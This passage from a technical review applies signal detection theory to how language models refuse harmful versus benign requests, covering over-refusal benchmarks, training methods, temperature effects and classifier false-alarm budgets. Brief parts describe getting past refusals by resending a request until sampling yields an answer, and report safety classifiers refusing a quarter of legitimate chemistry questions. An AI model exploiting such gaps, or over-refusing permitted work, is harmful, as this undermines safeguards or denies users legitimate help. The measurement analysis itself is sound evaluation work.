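If this is near 1, a moved threshold is a good explanation. If it is 0.1, a moved threshold could explain it only if the harmful evidence were ten times as spread out as the benign evidence, which is hard to believe. A negative value rules out a threshold change, because H and FA moved in opposite directions.

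### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* introduces a training method meant to improve discrimination, based on the idea that training a model on one request also changes its responses to similar ones. If a harmless question about killing a Python process affects the model's weights in nearly the same way as a violent request, teaching the model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. The researchers confirmed that harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones had unusually similar effects on the weights, and that ordinary safety training barely changed this similarity.

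Contrastive refinement adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another set. It trains the model to push the activations for the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts.

The table compares models trained with and without the extra stage. FA is the share of OR-Bench's hard benign requests that the model refused, and H is the share of responses to 938 harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe. Both d' and c are calculated from these rates.

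| Model | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 1.17 → 1.83 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.66 → 0.29 | 1.23 → 2.11 | −1.03 → −0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.15 | 1.70 → 2.38 | −0.62 → −0.15 |

d' rises by 0.67 to 0.88. The margins of error are only about ±0.2, even without pairing. The larger two models also became less ready to refuse.

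A threshold change does not plausibly explain the higher d'. For the smallest model, H rose while FA fell. For a threshold change to explain the results for the other two models, the slopes would have to be 0.09 and 0.17, which means the evidence for harmful prompts would have to be about 11 and 6 times as spread out as the evidence for benign ones.

SCANS, an older method that adjusts the model's activations as it runs, reduced FA even further on the smallest model, to 0.13, but H also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65. Its d' was 1.51, compared with 1.17 for ordinary safety training, and its required slope is 0.36. Unequal variances could plausibly account for much of the gain in d'. SCANS would look better than contrastive refinement if judged only by over-refusal.

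The hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) come from different kinds of judge, so the absolute values of d' are unreliable. The comparison between versions should be less affected, because the same judges labelled both. The margins of error account for the choice of requests but not the randomness of training, so repeating the training with different random seeds would be a useful check.

The gain in d' also depends on the test. For the smallest model, d' rises by 1.74 on XSTest, whose safe prompts were used in the refinement stage, and by 0.67 on OR-Bench.

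### Successive versions of AI agents

The same method can compare versions of a model, as in Liu and colleagues' study of when agents should act. The study, which has little to do with harmful requests, uses 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains one task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version it should decline or ask about. For example, the altered version of a request to cancel a flight and book another might contain contradictory instructions for the new booking.

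The signal is a task on which the agent should hold back. A hit is holding back on such a task, and a false alarm is holding back on a task it should have carried out. A higher c means a stronger bias towards acting. The table gives the hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (FA) implied by the published d' and c.

| Versions | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
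| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.09 | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |

In both families, the newer model held back less often on both kinds of task. For DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues report a paired interval of 0.14 to 0.41 for the rise in c. They describe discrimination as flat and suggest that training that rewards action could explain the shift. The required slope is 0.83, which fits a threshold change well.

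Calling d' "flat" is too strong, though, because it could have risen by 0.4 or fallen by 0.3. The separate intervals for the two versions' d' imply a margin of about ±0.35 for the difference. A paired interval for Δd' would probably be narrower, but Liu and colleagues published a paired interval only for c.

For GPT-5.5, d' rose by 0.41, with a margin of about ±0.34 calculated from the separate intervals. The required slope is 0.25. Discrimination probably improved, and the model's bias towards acting also increased.

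Liu and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could make agents more careful. The mild version allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. The strong version required it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not to proceed if any check failed. Each cell below gives d' followed by c.

| Model | No addition | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
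| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49, 0.85 | 1.72, 0.42 | 1.90, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32, 0.76 | 1.35, 0.38 | 1.80, 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73, 0.01 | 1.79, −0.34 | 1.77, −0.65 |

Every addition lowered the criterion, c. For DeepSeek, the mild version had little other effect, while the strong version produced almost the same c but raised d' by 0.48. Opus had started with no bias toward refusing or complying, and the strong version changed only its c. The share of task pairs that Opus handled correctly on both sides fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, while Gemini's share rose from 40.1% to 62.9%.

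A system prompt can therefore improve discrimination, at least when it lists the problems to look for. But Liu and colleagues wrote the strong version knowing exactly what kinds of problem their test contained, so it might help less with other kinds. The Gemini comparison also changed more than the prompt, because the runs with the added instructions reached the model through a different service.

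### Fitting a slope and a crossing point to graded evidence

So far, each request or task has had one of two labels. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each question a graded evidence score. Like the work of Liu and colleagues, it is about when a model should act, not whether it should refuse harmful requests.

Their questions describe a physical situation and ask whether using a certain tool would be wise. The situation has a value v, with the goal at zero, and the tool changes this value by an amount m. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to the goal:

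ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

For example, a very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier with m = 2 brings it to zero, so ΔU = 2. An industrial dehumidifier with m = −3 makes it drier, so ΔU = 2 − 5 = −3. The correct answer is yes whenever ΔU is above zero.

Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to the share of yes answers at each score:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures discrimination, because a steeper curve means the model's answers depend more on the evidence. The crossing point τ is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. A positive τ means the model answers yes less readily than the rule warrants.

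Dong and colleagues use the same evidence scale for every model, where zero marks the boundary between a correct yes and a correct no. This fixed zero is an advantage over c, which changes with the difficulty of the test.

They used the method to test whether training could move the criterion alone. They added a direction to a model's activations that made the model say yes more readily, then trained an unaltered copy to reproduce the resulting answer probabilities. The table shows the results on questions held out from training.

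| Model | a | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 |

Dong and colleagues resampled the situations in pairs and counted a change as significant if it exceeded twice its standard error. The change in τ was significant for every model except Gemma, where it fell just short. No change in a was significant. They also applied a stricter test of whether a had stayed the same. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, any change in a was within ±0.12, but the data were inconclusive for the other two models.

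Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope a to between 1.09 and 1.56 and brought τ close to zero. Part of the change in τ comes from the steeper slope, because τ roughly tracks c/d' across models. For Qwen3 8B, the steeper slope alone would have reduced τ from 2.33 to about 1, so the rest of the fall to −0.02 suggests that the criterion also moved.

The graded scores mattered less than intended because models responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative but hardly at all to its size. A step function predicted their answers as well as the curve did. In 9 of the 21 models with the most reliable values of τ, the observed share of yes answers never reached 50%, so for those models τ describes only the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the ranking of models.

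A model may also tend to answer "no" whatever the question. To detect this, Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a tendency to answer "no". Most of the change in τ from training on the altered model's answers was likewise a stronger tendency to answer "yes". That tendency doesn't explain the whole change in Qwen3 8B and Gemma, because their criterion also moved on two tests without yes-or-no answers, and moved more than it did after training that simply favoured "yes".

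Using this method for refusals would require a harm score for each request, with zero at the point where the policy switches from answering to refusing. The scores for humidifiers and damp rooms can be calculated, but people would have to agree on the scores for harmful requests, and those scores couldn't include the models' own refusals.

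## Where a single-threshold model fits generated text poorly

Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Signal detection theory allows for this kind of randomness, since it assumes that a listener's evidence varies each time the same tone sounds. But a hearing experiment repeats one tone hundreds of times, whereas a refusal test sends hundreds of different requests, usually once each. The d' from a refusal test therefore reflects both differences between requests and differences between responses to the same request.

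### Each request has its own refusal probability

Let p be the share of refusals an evaluator would get by sending one request a very large number of times with the same settings. On average, H is the mean p of the harmful requests and FA is the mean p of the benign ones.

Suppose a test has two harmful requests, with refusal probabilities p = 0.9 and 0.6, and two benign ones, with p = 0.4 and 0.1. Single responses give H = 0.75 and FA = 0.25 on average, so d' is about 1.35. Yet both harmful requests have a higher p than both benign ones, so ranking the requests by p separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Users normally get one response, so d' describes what they experience. The AUC describes how well the model's refusal probabilities separate the requests, which a single response only partly reveals.

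The same distinction applies to normal distributions. Suppose the average evidence for harmful and benign requests differs by Δ, individual requests vary around those averages with standard deviation σ_b, and each response adds random noise with standard deviation σ_w. Then

d' from single responses = Δ/√(σ_b² + σ_w²)

d' from refusal probabilities = Δ/σ_b

If the two standard deviations are equal, the second value is 1.41 times the first. A low d' from single responses may therefore come from erratic responses rather than from confusion between harmful and benign requests. A developer would fix those problems in different ways.

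### Refusal frequency as a score

An evaluator can estimate p by sending each request n times and counting the refusals. The fraction refused serves as a refusal score, even for commercial models that return only text. The table shows how well this score ranks the four requests above, and how many responses a test with 600 harmful and 1,000 benign requests would need.

| Responses per request | AUC in the example | Responses for the larger test |
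|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 32,000 |

The judge also has to label all those responses. Even with 20 responses per request, the score can't distinguish among requests that the model nearly always refuses, or among those it nearly always answers. A request with no refusals in 20 responses could still have a refusal probability p of up to about 14%.

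If the goal is only to estimate H and FA, sending new requests gives more precise estimates than repeating old ones. If the harmful requests were all like the two in the example, sending 1,000 requests once each would give H a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for sending 200 requests five times each. Repeats are useful for building a curve or judging individual requests.

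The curve from this score describes a system that writes n drafts and refuses if enough of them are refusals. In the example, a majority vote over three drafts gives H = 0.81 and FA = 0.19, which raises d' to 1.76 but takes three times the computation.

Users can exploit the same randomness by resending a request. If a user sent the p = 0.9 request from the example ten times, the chance of ten refusals would be only 35%. Howard and colleagues drew ten random responses to each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal at a temperature of 1, and 15% to 38% did at a temperature of 2. Some of these prompts are benign, and a non-refusal doesn't always give harmful help, but H from single responses overstates the protection against a persistent user.

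Estimating p from the probability of typical refusal phrases takes less compute than repeated sampling. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that adding up these probabilities favours short phrases, because each extra token lowers a phrase's probability. It instead divides each phrase's log-probability by the phrase's number of tokens and keeps the highest value. This helps when comparing languages that need different numbers of tokens for the same phrase, but the result no longer estimates p. A two-token phrase with a probability of 0.3 scores −0.60, while a four-token phrase with a probability of 0.2 scores −0.40, so the less likely refusal gets the higher score.

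### How often the label changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured this variation. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

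Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial answer. Across the four models, the share of prompts with more than one label averaged 24.9% when the three labels were kept separate, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts. With the temperature fixed, it matched the majority label of the five seeds on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because each response also counted towards the majority.

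Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real risk for individual prompts, but it is much smaller for H because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If 7.5% of single responses differ from the majority, random sampling adds to H a standard error of at most √(0.075/876), or 0.9 percentage points.

Unstable prompts, which Larsen defined as those where fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreed, were concentrated in certain topics. They made up 89% of the 112 copyright requests, 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. On 7.9% of all prompts, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of responses, which casts doubt on the claim in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* that truly ambiguous requests are very rare.

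Some of the variation came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. At that rate, judge noise alone would produce mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 prompts, compared with the 81 that had them. The same check on Llama found mixed labels for only one of 643 prompts. Labelling identical responses only once, as Howard and colleagues did, removes this noise.

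Larsen used no benign prompts, so the study can't show how stable false alarms are or how randomness affects d'.

### Temperature as a threshold control

Temperature is a single setting that changes how a model responds, so it's tempting to treat it as a threshold. It divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable.

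In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested the threshold idea on factual questions. Three models each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, giving 168,000 trials. Correct answers were the signal, incorrect answers the noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Before collecting the data, Cacioli predicted that changing the temperature would move the criterion but barely change the AUC.

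Both the AUC and the criterion rose from the lowest temperature to the highest. The AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, far more than the 0.016 that the study's simulations allowed for. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on one question set, the criterion c rose from −2.51 to −1.43. That model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the higher AUC does not reflect greater knowledge.

Cacioli attributes the result to temperature changing the answer itself, and therefore which trials count as signal and which as noise. In a hearing experiment, a listener who adopts a stricter threshold can't turn a trial with a tone into a trial without one.

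The absolute figures are doubtful because a human check found that the scoring program missed about 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that comparisons between temperatures still hold because the same questions produce the same wordy answers each time. That argument is weaker at high temperatures, where the answers vary most, but a scoring problem seems unlikely to explain such a consistent rise.

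This particular difficulty doesn't carry over to refusals. The evaluator decides whether a request is harmful before the model responds, and no temperature can change that label. But temperature may still change discrimination, as a simplified model shows. Suppose the model chooses between one token that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, and let L be the log-odds of refusing at temperature 1. At temperature T, the log-odds are L/T. Adding a bias to a refusal token shifts L by the same amount for every request, just as moving a threshold does. Raising the temperature instead pulls every p towards 0.5. For the four requests from earlier, this gives:

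| Temperature | p, harmful | p, benign | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99, 0.69 | 0.31, 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

In this example, temperature changes only d', whereas a threshold control should change only the criterion. The criterion stays at zero because the example is symmetrical.

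Real models choose among many thousands of tokens. The WildJailbreak refusal rates given earlier for seven models came from greedy decoding, and Howard and colleagues also published rates for the same prompts at temperature 2. The table shows the change from greedy decoding to temperature 2, with d' and c calculated from the published rates. Garbled text counts as a miss on harmful prompts and as a false alarm on benign ones.

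| Model | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 → 0.732 | 0.060 → 0.052 | 2.25 → 2.24 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.865 → 0.839 | 0.092 → 0.082 | 2.43 → 2.38 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.883 → 0.787 | 0.081 → 0.153 | 2.59 → 1.82 | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.822 → 0.804 | 0.147 → 0.144 | 1.97 → 1.92 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.850 → 0.786 | 0.117 → 0.103 | 2.23 → 2.06 | 0.08 → 0.24 |
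| Gemma 4 12B | 0.769 → 0.757 | 0.062 → 0.057 | 2.27 → 2.28 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 → 0.719 | 0.058 → 0.070 | 2.21 → 2.05 | 0.47 → 0.45 |

In five of the seven models, H and FA both fell and c rose, much as if the threshold had moved up a little. This is probably because a high temperature spreads probability over many tokens, most of which don't begin a refusal. Qwen3.8's d' fell by 0.77, but up to 7% of its outputs were garbled, the most of any model, which could explain much of the fall.

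Temperature is a weak control even where it acts like a threshold. Going from greedy decoding to a temperature of 2, a very high setting, raised c by at most 0.16, compared with a difference of 0.25 between Answer and Refuse prompts in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth. Similarly, in *Please refuse to answer me!*, raising Llama 3's temperature from 0 to 0.8 reduced refusals on OR-Bench only from 67% to 62%, while refusals of malicious prompts stayed above 99%.

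Phrase matching would misrepresent these changes. Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5's responses to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. A panel of three judge models classified 95.6% of the responses as refusals at a temperature of 1 and 92.5% at 2. But the share of responses that matched a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, mostly because the wording changed.

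### Pooling harm categories

A model may refuse questions about weapons more readily than questions about copyright. Pooling the two categories lowers d', just as pooling two system prompts did earlier. If the rates are the same as in that example, d' is 2 in each category (c = −1 for weapons and +1 for copyright), but the pooled d' is 1.28.

An uneven mixture of categories can distort the pooled d' more. If all the harmful requests were about weapons and all the benign ones about copyright, H would be 0.977, FA would be 0.023 and the pooled d' would be 4. If the categories were swapped, H and FA would both be 0.5 and the pooled d' would be 0, even though the model's discrimination within each category would be the same in both cases.

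Real test sets can be uneven in this way. Gupta and Tanwisuth took 400 of their 600 unsafe requests from HarmBench, which includes copyright requests, but took all their safe requests from XSTest, which has no copyright category. If a model readily answers copyright requests, H falls, but FA does not include the matching reduction in false alarms.

If the mix of harmful and benign requests is the same in every category and the thresholds are roughly normally distributed, the size of the effect is

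pooled d' ≈ d'/√(1 + σ_t²)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the thresholds, in units of the evidence's standard deviation. Small differences between thresholds hardly matter. To plot one point for each prompt family, Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled three levels of clarity whose mean c values differed by at most 0.14. A difference of that size lowers d' by less than 1%.

When the thresholds differ more, the evaluator can calculate d' for each category and average the results. The probit regression described earlier can also estimate one shared d' with a separate criterion c_k for each category k:

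P(refusal) = Φ(d'x − c_k)

Both methods need harmful and benign requests in every category. With 60 harmful and 100 benign requests in a category, and rates like model A's, the margin of error for that category's d' is about ±0.6. For the average d' over ten such categories, it is about ±0.19.

### Mixing two configurations at random

A developer may have two configurations, one too strict and one too lenient, with nothing in between. Using configuration 1 for a random share w of requests and configuration 2 for the rest gives

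H = w × H₁ + (1 − w) × H₂

FA = w × FA₁ + (1 − w) × FA₂

As w goes from 0 to 1, the operating point moves along the straight line between the two configurations, so the evaluator can plot every point on that line without running another test.

A configuration that falls below the line between two others on the ROC plot isn't worth using. Suppose one configuration has FA = 0.02 and H = 0.60, and another has FA = 0.20 and H = 0.92. Using the second for four requests in nine, and the first for the rest, gives FA = 0.10 and H = 0.74. A third configuration with FA = 0.10 and H = 0.70 is worse than this mixture.

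Moving a single threshold is usually better than mixing two. An even mixture of the two thresholds in the weapons and copyright example has H = 0.739 and FA = 0.261. A single threshold with d' = 2 would give H = 0.913 at the same false-alarm rate. The J of a mixture is always the weighted average of the two configurations' J values, but its d' can be lower than either configuration's d'.

Mixing also has practical drawbacks. Two people could send the same benign question and, by chance, one could get an answer and the other a refusal. Someone with a harmful request could keep resending it until it reached the lenient configuration and got a response. Always assigning the same text to the same configuration would keep exact repeats from working, but a small change in wording could send the request to a different configuration. Mixtures are therefore more useful for comparing configurations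 than for running a service.

### Refusals that begin partway through an answer

The single-threshold model has one decision per request, but a language model can start to comply and then stop. Howard and colleagues give the example of a response that offers help with creative writing, then declines to write fake reviews. They found only 31 such responses among 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding, or 0.36%. All but one came from three of the seven models. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content.

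That count probably underestimates late refusals. The models could write at most 128 tokens, so a refusal in the third paragraph would often have come too late to appear. The count also includes only responses that the judges labelled as refusals. If a model gave half the instructions and then stopped, the judges might have labelled the response a non-refusal. A clear rule for labelling such partial answers would still miss any refusal that would have come after the token limit.

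If a system can stop at several points in a response, its false-alarm rate depends on the length of the response. For example, if a filter checks each paragraph and has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping a benign answer at each check, it would stop 0.5% of one-paragraph answers but 4.9% of ten-paragraph answers at the same threshold. Evaluators should therefore report the maximum response length along with H and FA.

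Cacioli's general reply to such objections is that signal detection theory can be a framework for measuring performance without describing how the model works. This is a good defence of H and FA, which count outcomes however the system produced them. The defence is weaker when d' is used to predict what would happen at another threshold, because the system must then behave at least roughly as if it had a single threshold. An evaluator can check this only by testing more than one setting.

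### Points, swept curves and fitted curves

The ROC plot by Gupta and Tanwisuth shows observed points and a fitted curve for each model. Each fitted curve runs from corner to corner, including regions where no setting has put the model. At the study's average d', the curve gives a hit rate of about 97% for a false-alarm rate of 30%. But the difference in mean c between Answer and Refuse prompts corresponds to a range of false-alarm rates of only about 4% to 7%. The curve therefore doesn't show that a developer could reach the 30% point by rewriting the system prompt.

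The best way to present results depends on what the evaluator measured:

- **Separate points** suit results from different system prompts, temperatures or model versions. A line between two points is appropriate only if it is straight and represents a random mixture.
- **A swept curve** suits a test where every request has a score under one configuration. The evaluator should name the score, give the number of responses per request if it is a refusal frequency, and mark the model's ordinary operating point on the same plot.
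- **A fitted curve** suits a system with several operating points on the same requests, if those points lie close to a straight line when plotted as z(H) against z(FA). The evaluator should show the points, give the slope so that readers can see whether the variances look equal, and draw the curve only over the false-alarm rates that the test covered.

With a single operating point, the evaluator can publish H, FA and d' without drawing a curve.

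## Choosing how readily a model should refuse

Measuring d' and c shows where a system's threshold is. The right threshold depends on how common harmful requests are in real use and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a refusal test can't measure either.

### Deriving the best threshold

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Correct responses cost nothing. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, given the evidence, answering it has an expected cost of p × C_M and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Refusing is cheaper when

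p/(1 − p) > C_FA/C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is for a harmful request as for a benign one. The system should therefore refuse when

likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − π) × C_FA] / [π × C_M]

This rule works for any two distributions. Under the equal-variance model, evidence that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between the means has a likelihood ratio of e^(d'x). Setting this equal to β gives the best criterion:

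c = ln β / d'

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and d' = 3. Then β = 0.999/(0.001 × 100) = 9.99, and c = 2.30/3 = 0.77. The second row of the table shows this case, and the other rows differ only in how bad a miss is.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | H | FA | Misses per 100,000 requests | False alarms per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
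| 10 | 1.53 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 51 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 23 | 1,170 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.067 | 7 | 6,670 |
| 10,000 | −0.77 | 0.99 | 0.232 | 1 | 23,200 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms but the developer uses the threshold from the row for 1,000, the total harm roughly doubles, from the equivalent of 3,500 false alarms to 7,300. Misjudging how common harmful requests are does the same damage, because β depends on π and C_M almost entirely through their product.

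A weak detector should refuse very few requests when harmful ones are rare. With d' = 1 and a cost ratio of 100, the best c is 2.30, at which the detector catches only 4% of harmful requests. Lowering the threshold would add false alarms faster than it prevented misses.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Precision falls when harmful requests are rare, as the section on ROC curves showed. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system with H = 0.95 and FA = 0.01 makes 95 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones in 100,000 requests, so its precision is under 9%. For half its refusals to be correct, FA would have to fall below 0.001.

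A refusal threshold can be appropriate even when precision is low. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the 95 correct refusals avoid the equivalent of 9,500 false alarms, far more than the 999 that the system causes. With that weighting, the system should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs behind classifiers deliberately set to block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

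### The costs built into J and F1

A developer who picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J is assuming, perhaps without noticing, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Maximizing H − FA is the same as setting β = 1, which is right only if a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad.

Collot and colleagues recommend calibrating judges' thresholds by maximizing J, because a judge's J determines how well it preserves differences between models. That reason does not apply to a system that refuses requests.

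F1 implies a very different price. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × hits / (refusals + harmful requests)

F1 is twice the number of harmful requests refused, divided by the total number of refusals plus the total number of harmful requests. Refusing one more request, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. With d' = 3 and one harmful request in 1,000, the highest possible F1 is 0.41, so a system that maximizes F1 refuses when p exceeds about 0.21. This threshold treats a miss as about four times as bad as a false alarm.

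| Measure maximized | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | c | H | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2.30 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| F1 | 3.9 | 1.85 | 0.36 | 0.0004 |
| Youden's J | 999 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.067 |

All three rows describe the same detector. Tuning it for F1 here would produce a system that answers 64% of harmful requests, which few developers would accept.

### Equal-cost lines

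The expected cost per request is

π × C_M × (1 − H) + (1 − π) × C_FA × FA

On an ROC plot, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope β, and lines closer to the top left corner have lower expected cost. The best point on a smooth ROC curve is where one of these lines just touches it. If the curve comes from a threshold sweep, an evaluator can calculate the expected cost at each point and choose the point where it is lowest.

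These lines can also be used to compare two fixed operating points. In the protein-screening test by Ali and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 83% of the toxin stand-ins and 38% of the benign controls, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76% and 7%. The line through these points has a slope of 0.21, so Sonnet's operating point is better only if β is below 0.21. With one harmful request in 1,000, a miss would have to be more than about 4,800 times as bad as a false alarm. Even then the advantage is doubtful, because the 95% intervals for the two hit rates overlap widely (74% to 88% for Sonnet and 64% to 85% for Opus).

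When harmful requests are rare, the lines are usually steep and the left edge of the plot matters most, which is why partial AUC is used. A detector with a lower full AUC can then be the better choice. In the invented example below, the first detector's harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. The second detector's harmful scores are twice as spread out as its benign ones, like those of detector Q in the section on ROC curves. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and each case uses its best threshold. The combined weight of misses and false alarms is given as an equivalent number of false alarms per 100,000 requests.

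| Detector | AUC | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 0.94 | 6,400 | 27,100 |
| Wider harmful spread | 0.90 | 4,900 | 31,200 |

The detector with the lower AUC does better when a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches more blatant requests with few false alarms. When a miss is treated as 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold is low enough that the other detector does better.

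Hu's *Safety-Flag* applies the same cost formula to models that label content as harmful or benign. It finds that OLMo 2 7B has the lowest cost when harmful content is rare. OLMo misses 54% of harmful content and flags 10% of benign content, while Qwen2.5 32B misses 9% and flags 19%.

Hu's comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. With 10% harmful content and equal costs, OLMo's expected cost is 0.14 per item, compared with 0.10 for flagging nothing. Flagging nothing also has a lower expected cost in the other four combinations of prevalence and cost where OLMo ranks first. The general point that the best model depends on prevalence and costs still holds, but a model worth using must also have a lower expected cost than flagging nothing.

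### False-alarm budgets on real traffic

A developer can avoid specifying a cost ratio by limiting the share of benign requests that the system may refuse, then choosing the threshold that reaches this limit. The developer also doesn't need to estimate π, which is difficult because it requires finding enough harmful requests in real traffic. If harmful requests are rare, FA can't be much higher than the overall refusal rate, so the developer can check that the system stays within the limit without labelling any requests.

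In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe using this procedure at Anthropic for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the four systems they tested refused 0.036% to 0.073% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for a previous system in 2025. The final version refused 0.05% during a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The refusal rate on public conversations only roughly predicted the rate on Anthropic's traffic, so a developer still needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

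A limit on the false-alarm rate also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With d' = 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives c = 1.59 and H = 0.46. That threshold is right if one request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, or if one in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 850 times as bad.

Block rates also depend on whether they are measured per query or per session. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. If each of 50 requests had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a block, about 4.9% of sessions would have at least one block. The Fable figure also covers more kinds of harm than the per-query figure and includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

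An average false-alarm rate over all users can hide a much higher rate for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% on the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. If questions like those in GPQA made up one request in 1,000, their false alarms would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A developer could therefore stay within an overall limit of 0.1% while refusing a quarter of what professional chemists ask. Setting a separate limit for each group of users would prevent this. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-alarm rates on these questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is how well the classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

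### Bounding unnecessary interventions during decoding

A budget can also apply while the model writes its response. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a partial response as the probability that the model will finish it safely. The method proposes one token at a time, estimates V with that token added, and rejects the token if V is below a threshold v. If it rejects every candidate, it uses the one with the highest V.

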